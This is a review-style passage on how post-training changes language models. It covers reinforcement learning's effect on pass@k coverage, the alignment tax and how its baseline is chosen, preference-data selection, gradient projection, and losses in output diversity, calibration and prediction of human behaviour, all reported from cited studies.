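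The choice of training problems also affects coverage. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), coverage falls because training continues on problems that the model already solves. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two benchmarks. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times also became solvable. This second finding is weaker, because a model that solves a problem 0.2 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and could solve it in the next 256 attempts without any training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also selects problems by what the model can solve given many attempts, and argues that this extends the model's abilities beyond those of its base.

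The losses seem to occur on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains this with a simple model in which training settles on a wrong approach before it samples the rare correct one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) also concludes that a base model overtakes its trained version because training moves probability between problems, not because the base model sets an absolute limit.

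Most of these experiments use small models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening, though they think the discovered patterns were already dormant in the pretrained model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that training changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning.

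The two sides now disagree more about what counts as a new ability than about the measurements. Raising a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two changes what a user can do with the model, even if the base model could in principle have produced that solution.

### The same rewards with different base models

Tang and colleagues also trained a 104-billion-parameter base model with the same settings as the trillion-parameter one.

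| Base model | Training steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion parameters | 5,200 | 71.7 | 63.5 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 3,600 | 89.1 | 83.3 |

The larger model improved faster and finished about 20 points higher, despite training for fewer steps. Early training used a KL penalty against a fixed reference policy, mainly to keep training stable. Without it, a run on the smaller model collapsed.

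Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models at mathematics even when the rewards had little or nothing to do with correctness. Llama and OLMo models did not improve in this way. Such rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so training must have increased how often Qwen did something it could already do. Researchers who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily credit the reward for the base model's contribution.

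Qwen may also have seen some of the test problems during training. Wen and colleagues raise this possibility for MATH-500, a common set of competition problems, but can't check it without knowing Qwen2.5's training data. They give more weight to AIME 2025 because it appeared after that model's training cutoff. A later paper, *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, attributes the effect of uninformative rewards to memorization shortcuts that reinforcement learning activates.

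Contamination would also affect the pass@k dispute, because a base model that has memorized an answer will produce it given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues mostly tested Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, but they found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

Base models also differ in their reasoning habits. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) identified four associated with successful reinforcement learning: checking one's work, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. Qu recounts in *Primitives and Paths* (2026) that models lacking these habits improved less under identical training. Further pretraining on text rich in them turned a model that had stopped improving into one that kept improving. Developers could therefore change these habits in a base model before reinforcement learning.

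### Predicting the gains from the base model

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied all three stages in a controlled setting. According to Qu, the gains from reinforcement learning depended strongly on whether the tasks were close to the limit of what the model could already do. Spending part of a fixed computing budget on midtraining considerably improved how well the later reinforcement learning generalized.

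Accuracy before reinforcement learning is a poor predictor of these gains. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), cited by Qu, found that checkpoints with higher accuracy after SFT can end up worse after the same reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k and held-out loss were better predictors, as one would expect from the theory of coverage.

NVIDIA's researchers had a similar problem when the later stage was SFT. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 60.7 to 64.5 when the same SFT followed. Measurements on the base model, such as how well it predicted unseen code, also improved, but they did not track the later results closely enough to guide decisions, so the researchers compared candidates by running the same short SFT on each.

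Qu proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning: how often the model produces a complete solution, and how reliably it carries out each step when told which step to do. If both are high, reinforcement learning should make existing solutions more frequent. If the model knows the steps but almost never combines them, it may need examples of combinations first. If it doesn't know the steps, it needs to learn them some other way.

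To test this, Qu taught three small models to manipulate five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each problem used both operations in a sequence of two to four steps. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved in one attempt, before and after all three received the same reinforcement learning.

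| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 |
| The same, with 100 combined examples | 6 → 45 | 5 → 31 | 55 → 98 |
| The same, with 300 combined examples | 75 → 99 | 19 → 87 | 96 → 99 |

All three models in the second row carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a test problem in 64 attempts. Only Gemma then improved with reinforcement learning. According to its logs, it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once, which was apparently enough for it to learn from. A test of the base model can therefore miss a rare ability that determines whether reinforcement learning improves it.

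The frequency of complete solutions was a more useful measurement than scores on the separate steps. Some models scored close to zero on the second operation alone, yet used it correctly in a few combined problems and improved to between 17 and 40 percent. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing the steps separately improves the prediction. The experiments also cover only tiny models and an artificial task whose steps are known.

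### From ability to conduct

There is rarely any doubt that a base model can behave well. A model that gives a short reply to the moon prompt 5 percent of the time will almost certainly give at least one in 128 attempts, even if its other replies are long. At large k, the same model could score nearly 100 percent both for refusing a harmful request and for helping with it. Pass@k is therefore of little use for measuring conduct, because developers care about how often a model does something. For serious harms, they need every attempt to be acceptable, and a model that behaves well 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure.

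Training that only makes an existing behavior more frequent disappoints researchers looking for new abilities, but it may be all a developer wants when shaping a model's conduct. It can also bring out things that the model seems to lack when asked ordinary questions. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B-Instruct on obscure facts it didn't know, then tested it on unrelated facts that are common in web text but that it had failed to recall in three attempts. Accuracy rose from 0 to 10.1 percent, compared with 1.0 percent after SFT on the same data. Repeatedly training on the model's own fresh correct answers gave 9.6 percent, while doing so only once gave 2.4 percent. The experiment tested facts rather than values, but it shows that a model can already have something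 that tests rarely detect.

Rewards for mathematics also differ from rewards for conduct in that they all push towards the same correct answers. Rewards for conduct can push in opposite directions, because preferences depend on who labels the answers and a reward model can add values from its own base model. Reinforcement learning without SFT made the same Olmo 3 base model much safer or less safe, depending on the data and reward. A limit that the base model sets on mathematical ability therefore doesn't imply a similar limit on conduct.

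Reinforcement learning can reinforce a behavior only if the model sometimes produces it. This limit also applies to political answers, and it probably explains why reinforcement learning could not rebalance some of Liu, Xu and colleagues' checkpoints that gave one-sided answers. Qu's results suggest that training on a few demonstrations first could remove this obstacle, but nobody has yet tested that on political answers.

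## Comparing aligned models with their base models, and the alignment tax

Post-training can also make a model worse at some tasks. The alignment tax is a model's score on a test before alignment training minus its score afterwards, so a positive tax means the score fell. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid such a tax because it gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

### Which model counts as "before"

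The size of the tax, and even its sign, depends on which checkpoint is the baseline. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety data, first with SFT and then with DPO. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 67.3 to 57.1 after SFT and to 43.3 after DPO. The tax is 24 points measured from Meta's Instruct release, but about 14 points measured from the safety SFT checkpoint.

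Measuring the alignment tax from the pretrained base model can turn a loss into a gain. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model solved 29.0 percent of the MATH-500 problems within 20 attempts, and its instruction-tuned version solved 67.2 percent, which is a tax of −38 points. If a later safety stage lowered the tuned model's score by 10 points, the tax would be 10 points measured from the tuned model and −28 points measured from the base.

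Papers do not always describe their baseline accurately. Sun and colleagues define the tax as a loss from the pretrained model, but their experiments start from Instruct releases. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, also call their two starting models pretrained, although Meta and Alibaba had already aligned them. Both studies therefore measure the loss from additional alignment training, not from post-training as a whole. Tice and colleagues use "safety tax" for a different comparison, between finished models with different pretraining data.

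### Early measurements

RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language tests. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these drops by mixing in updates that trained the model to predict pretraining text. This helped on every test, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. It still scored lower than GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2.

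A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the two reading scores. Using GPT-3 as the reference policy instead of the checkpoint where RLHF began gave similar results, so keeping the model close to its base did not bring back the base's abilities. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and may rarely have resembled reading tests.

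Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the alignment tax depends on model size. They compared RLHF models of up to 52 billion parameters with their base models on seven tests. Small RLHF models did much worse than their base models. Those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models when the prompt contained only the question, and equally well when it also contained a few solved examples. Much of the gain may therefore have come from knowing how to respond to a question without examples, since a base model can pick this up from solved examples in the prompt.

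Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured how the tax changed during training. Starting from an SFT checkpoint of OpenLLaMA-3B, they repeatedly sampled several answers per prompt and trained the model on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

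Stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training with LoRA all reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best compromise was to average the weights from before and after RLHF:

θ_average = (1 − a) · θ_SFT + a · θ_RLHF

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the change to keep. Averaging beat training on pretraining text alongside the RLHF data on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. That text was still only about 0.01 percent of what the model had originally learned from.

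### Losses that depend on the task

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026), Yuan measured the tax on three narrow tasks, using eight training seeds. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with SFT on questions about company filings, then with DPO. About 70 percent of the preference pairs favored long, detailed answers over shortened ones without figures or dates. The rest favored calling the right software tool over calling the wrong one.

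| Task | SFT checkpoint | After DPO | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a filing | 97.50 | 96.95 | 0.55 |
| Write a tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | 3.52 |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | 93.75 | 63.59 | 30.16 |

The sorting task requires a bare label, while most of the preference pairs favored long answers. Accuracy on the task fell with every seed, to between 49 and 77 percent. Yuan suggests that the format mismatch explains the drop but notes that three tasks are too few to establish this. The SFT data also included these labels, so DPO may have undone what the model had just learned from it. Compared with the model before SFT, the final model might show a smaller loss or even a gain.

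Exact-match scoring could have made a change in formatting look like an alignment tax. Partway through DPO, it put accuracy on the extraction task at 62 percent, largely because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accepting both forms raised the figure to 99 percent. The errors on the sorting task were more serious. Some wrong answers were invented labels, such as one about quarterly revenue, but by the end of training most were valid labels for the wrong category.

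Tests also differ in how much they help the base model. With eight solved examples in the prompt and 20 attempts per problem, Munjal and colleagues found that the Llama 3 70B base model solved 95.4 percent of GSM8K problems and its tuned version 91.5 percent. The base versions of DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored 1.3 and 2.1 points higher than their tuned versions. The test conditions may explain why Bai and colleagues found instead that alignment improved their larger models. Those gains appeared only in prompts without examples, and allowing 20 attempts favors models that vary their answers, as base models usually do.

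### Lost ability and ability that prompting recovers

An aligned model that scores lower than its base model may still have the ability being tested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends giving the aligned model careful instructions or a few solved examples. If these restore the score, training suppressed the ability without erasing it. If they don't, it may only be that nobody has found the right prompt. The handbook also suggests diagnosing forgetting whenever the base model succeeds and the tuned model fails completely, but a refusal or a change of format would produce the same pattern.

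The same caution applies to the score before training. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT. Testing the base model with a bare prompt therefore understates its ability and makes the alignment tax look smaller than it is.

Differences in behavior can also depend on the prompt. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more than GPT-3 did. On this measure, post-training made the model more responsive to instructions but hardly changed its default behavior.

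### Choosing preference data to reduce the tax

Kim and colleagues looked for the preference pairs that do the most damage. They scored each pair on three features and kept the 5 percent with the lowest combined risk:

- The reference margin is the gap between the two answers' average log-probability per token under the starting model.
- The length difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths in tokens.
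- The similarity score measures how much vocabulary the pair shares with a set of general ability tests.

To test the reference margin, researchers divided the HH-RLHF data into fifths by it and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. The model's average score on five ability tests fell by 0.08 points after training on the lowest-risk fifth and by 3.48 after training on the highest-risk fifth. Because the margin is calculated from the starting model's probabilities, the same preference pair could reduce one model's abilities but not another's.

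This advice contradicts that of Diwan, Ergen and colleagues, who kept the pairs with wide gaps and got better ratings from GPT-4. The two studies measured success differently. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which may not reflect the quality of the answers it writes.

The next table shows their results for Llama on the harmlessness data, in percentage points.

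| Training data | Tax | Gain in preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5 percent | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| Selected 5 percent | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Nearly all of the reduction in the alignment tax comes from using less data. Selecting the data carefully reduces the tax only slightly more, but it improves what the model learns from the remaining pairs.

Kim and colleagues also varied beta from 0.01 to 0.5. A larger beta usually preserved more of the model's general ability, as expected from the formula for the optimum. The handbook's advice to lower beta to reduce the alignment tax therefore seems wrong, at least for DPO.

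### Removing harmful directions from the updates

Sun and colleagues keep all the data and change the updates instead. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which a small change affects the loss most. They compute gradients on about 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, then remove the part of each safety gradient that lies along those directions:

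g_new = g − (g · u₁) u₁ − (g · u₂) u₂

Here g is the safety gradient, and u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 calculated from the two sets of examples. In a model with only three weights, if g were (3, 4, 5) and the two directions were the first two axes, g_new would be (0, 0, 5). A small enough step along g_new leaves the loss on the general examples almost unchanged. This holds only near the current weights, so the method recalculates the directions every few steps. It protects other abilities only as far as the examples represent them.

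The table gives unweighted averages of their scores on four safety tests and six other tests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None (the Instruct release) | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| The same, with averaged weights | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| The same, with general examples mixed in | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| The same, with projected gradients | 80.0 | 47.9 |

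Projection cuts the tax from 6.3 to 1.4 points without lowering average safety. The two older remedies preserve about as much ability but lose much of the safety gain. Results are similar for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where projection cuts the tax from 5.1 to 1.9 points.

The paper's headline result is less informative. Projection raises the average relative gain across all ten tests from 19.7 to 33.0 percent, but small changes in very low scores count heavily in this average. On SimpleQA, a difficult test of facts, the score is 0.28 percent without projection and 3.28 percent with it, and this difference alone accounts for more than the whole rise in the average.

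### Output diversity

Alignment also changes behavior that accuracy does not measure. In 2024, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported that RLHF significantly reduces output diversity, the variety among a model's answers to the same prompt. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured diversity by how poorly a language model predicts each answer when given the earlier ones. On two sets of prompts, diversity fell at every step from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning.

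The decline is less regular in the Olmo 3 family. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the reasoning version loses most of its diversity during SFT, while the Instruct version loses most during DPO. Reinforcement learning then raises the reasoning version's diversity on most tasks, but it lowers the Instruct version's diversity on GSM8K by a further 37 percent of the base model's level. The RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, keep a median of 94 percent of the base model's diversity.

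These versions all come from the same base model. The standard objective favors narrow outputs, but the differences between versions show that the data and the order of the stages also determine how much variety remains.

Losing diversity does not always make a model worse. After SFT, the reasoning version keeps 36 percent of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it solves 92 percent of the problems, and 54 percent on a set of geometry problems, where it solves half. Some of the lost variety may therefore have been wrong answers. RL-Zero keeps nearly all of the base model's diversity in creative writing, but its stories win only about half of their comparisons, probably because nothing in its training rewarded better writing.

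### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if it gives each of 100 answers a probability of 70 percent, about 70 of them should be correct. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) note in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, citing work from 2022 and 2023, that calibration gets worse during post-training.

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum shows one way this can happen. Suppose a base model gives one of two answers a probability of 70 percent, and that answer is right 70 percent of the time. If the reward model always scores the more likely answer 1 unit higher and beta is 0.5, the optimum multiplies that answer's odds by 7.4. The trained model then gives the answer a probability of 95 percent, but the answer is still right only 70 percent of the time.

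In a test for social bias where the model compares two versions of a sentence, Ouyang and colleagues similarly found that InstructGPT became more certain of its choices when told to be respectful, whether or not those choices matched a stereotype.

### Predicting human behavior

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people in surveys and experiments, so it matters whether alignment preserves what a base model has learned about human behavior. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In bargaining, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round.

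The researchers gave each model the rules and the game so far, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "accept" and "reject". The model whose probabilities correlated better with the actual decisions won the comparison. The researchers left out a pair if either model assigned less than 80 percent total probability to the possible decisions, or if both models predicted poorly.

| Decisions | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
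|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in games with several rounds. Aligned models won in the last two settings, where people make a single decision without a history. Aligned models also won 130 of the 218 first-round comparisons in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, but base models won 169 of 182 from the second round on.

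Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people approve of or what a textbook recommends. In the one-shot games, aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, and people's choices were also fairly close to it. Over several rounds, people also retaliate, bluff and respond to each other's reputations, which the single-round equilibrium doesn't capture.

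Changing the prompt did not close the gap. Base models won by about five to one whether both models received plain text or the aligned model's chat format. They won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings, including one that asked the model to predict what a human would do. The gap is therefore unlikely to be a simple prompting problem, although fine-tuning might still recover the ability. Aligned models succeeded in one-shot games, which rules out a general loss of ability.

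Qwen models supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons, so these amount to fewer than 235 independent comparisons. The pairs also match models by developer, but a developer's aligned model is not always built from its released base model, as was the case with InternLM2.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar effect in a much larger collection of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. They measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Post-trained Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models almost always did worse than their base models. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training.

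After post-training, the models' most likely answer matched people's choices less often. Greater confidence in the same predictions wouldn't change the most likely answer, so it can't fully explain the result. Describing the participant in the prompt, including age, nationality and education, made almost no difference.

The two studies seem to disagree about risky choices. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every area they tested, including choices between gambles, but aligned models predicted choices in Shapira and colleagues' lotteries better than base models did. The difference may come from the format. Each of Binz and colleagues' transcripts contains a participant's whole session, so most predictions follow a history of earlier choices, as in the later rounds of a game, while Shapira and colleagues' lottery problems include no history.

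### What can explain a gap

A large gap between a base model and its aligned version shows that post-training changed the model, but not which stage caused the change. Shapira and colleagues suggest preference optimization, because raters reward cooperative and socially acceptable answers. Their comparison can't test this, because released models have typically gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Running the same prediction tests on checkpoints from each stage would show when the change occurs.

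The gap also doesn't show how another base model would have behaved after the same post-training. Binz and colleagues found that the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. They suggest that newer post-training methods move models further from human behavior. But the base models also became better at predicting people, so there was more accuracy to lose. Applying the same post-training to an old and a new Qwen base would separate these explanations.

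There is better evidence that the tuning data determine the direction of the change. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from earlier experiments. On tasks absent from its training, its predictions of people improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the size of the usual loss.
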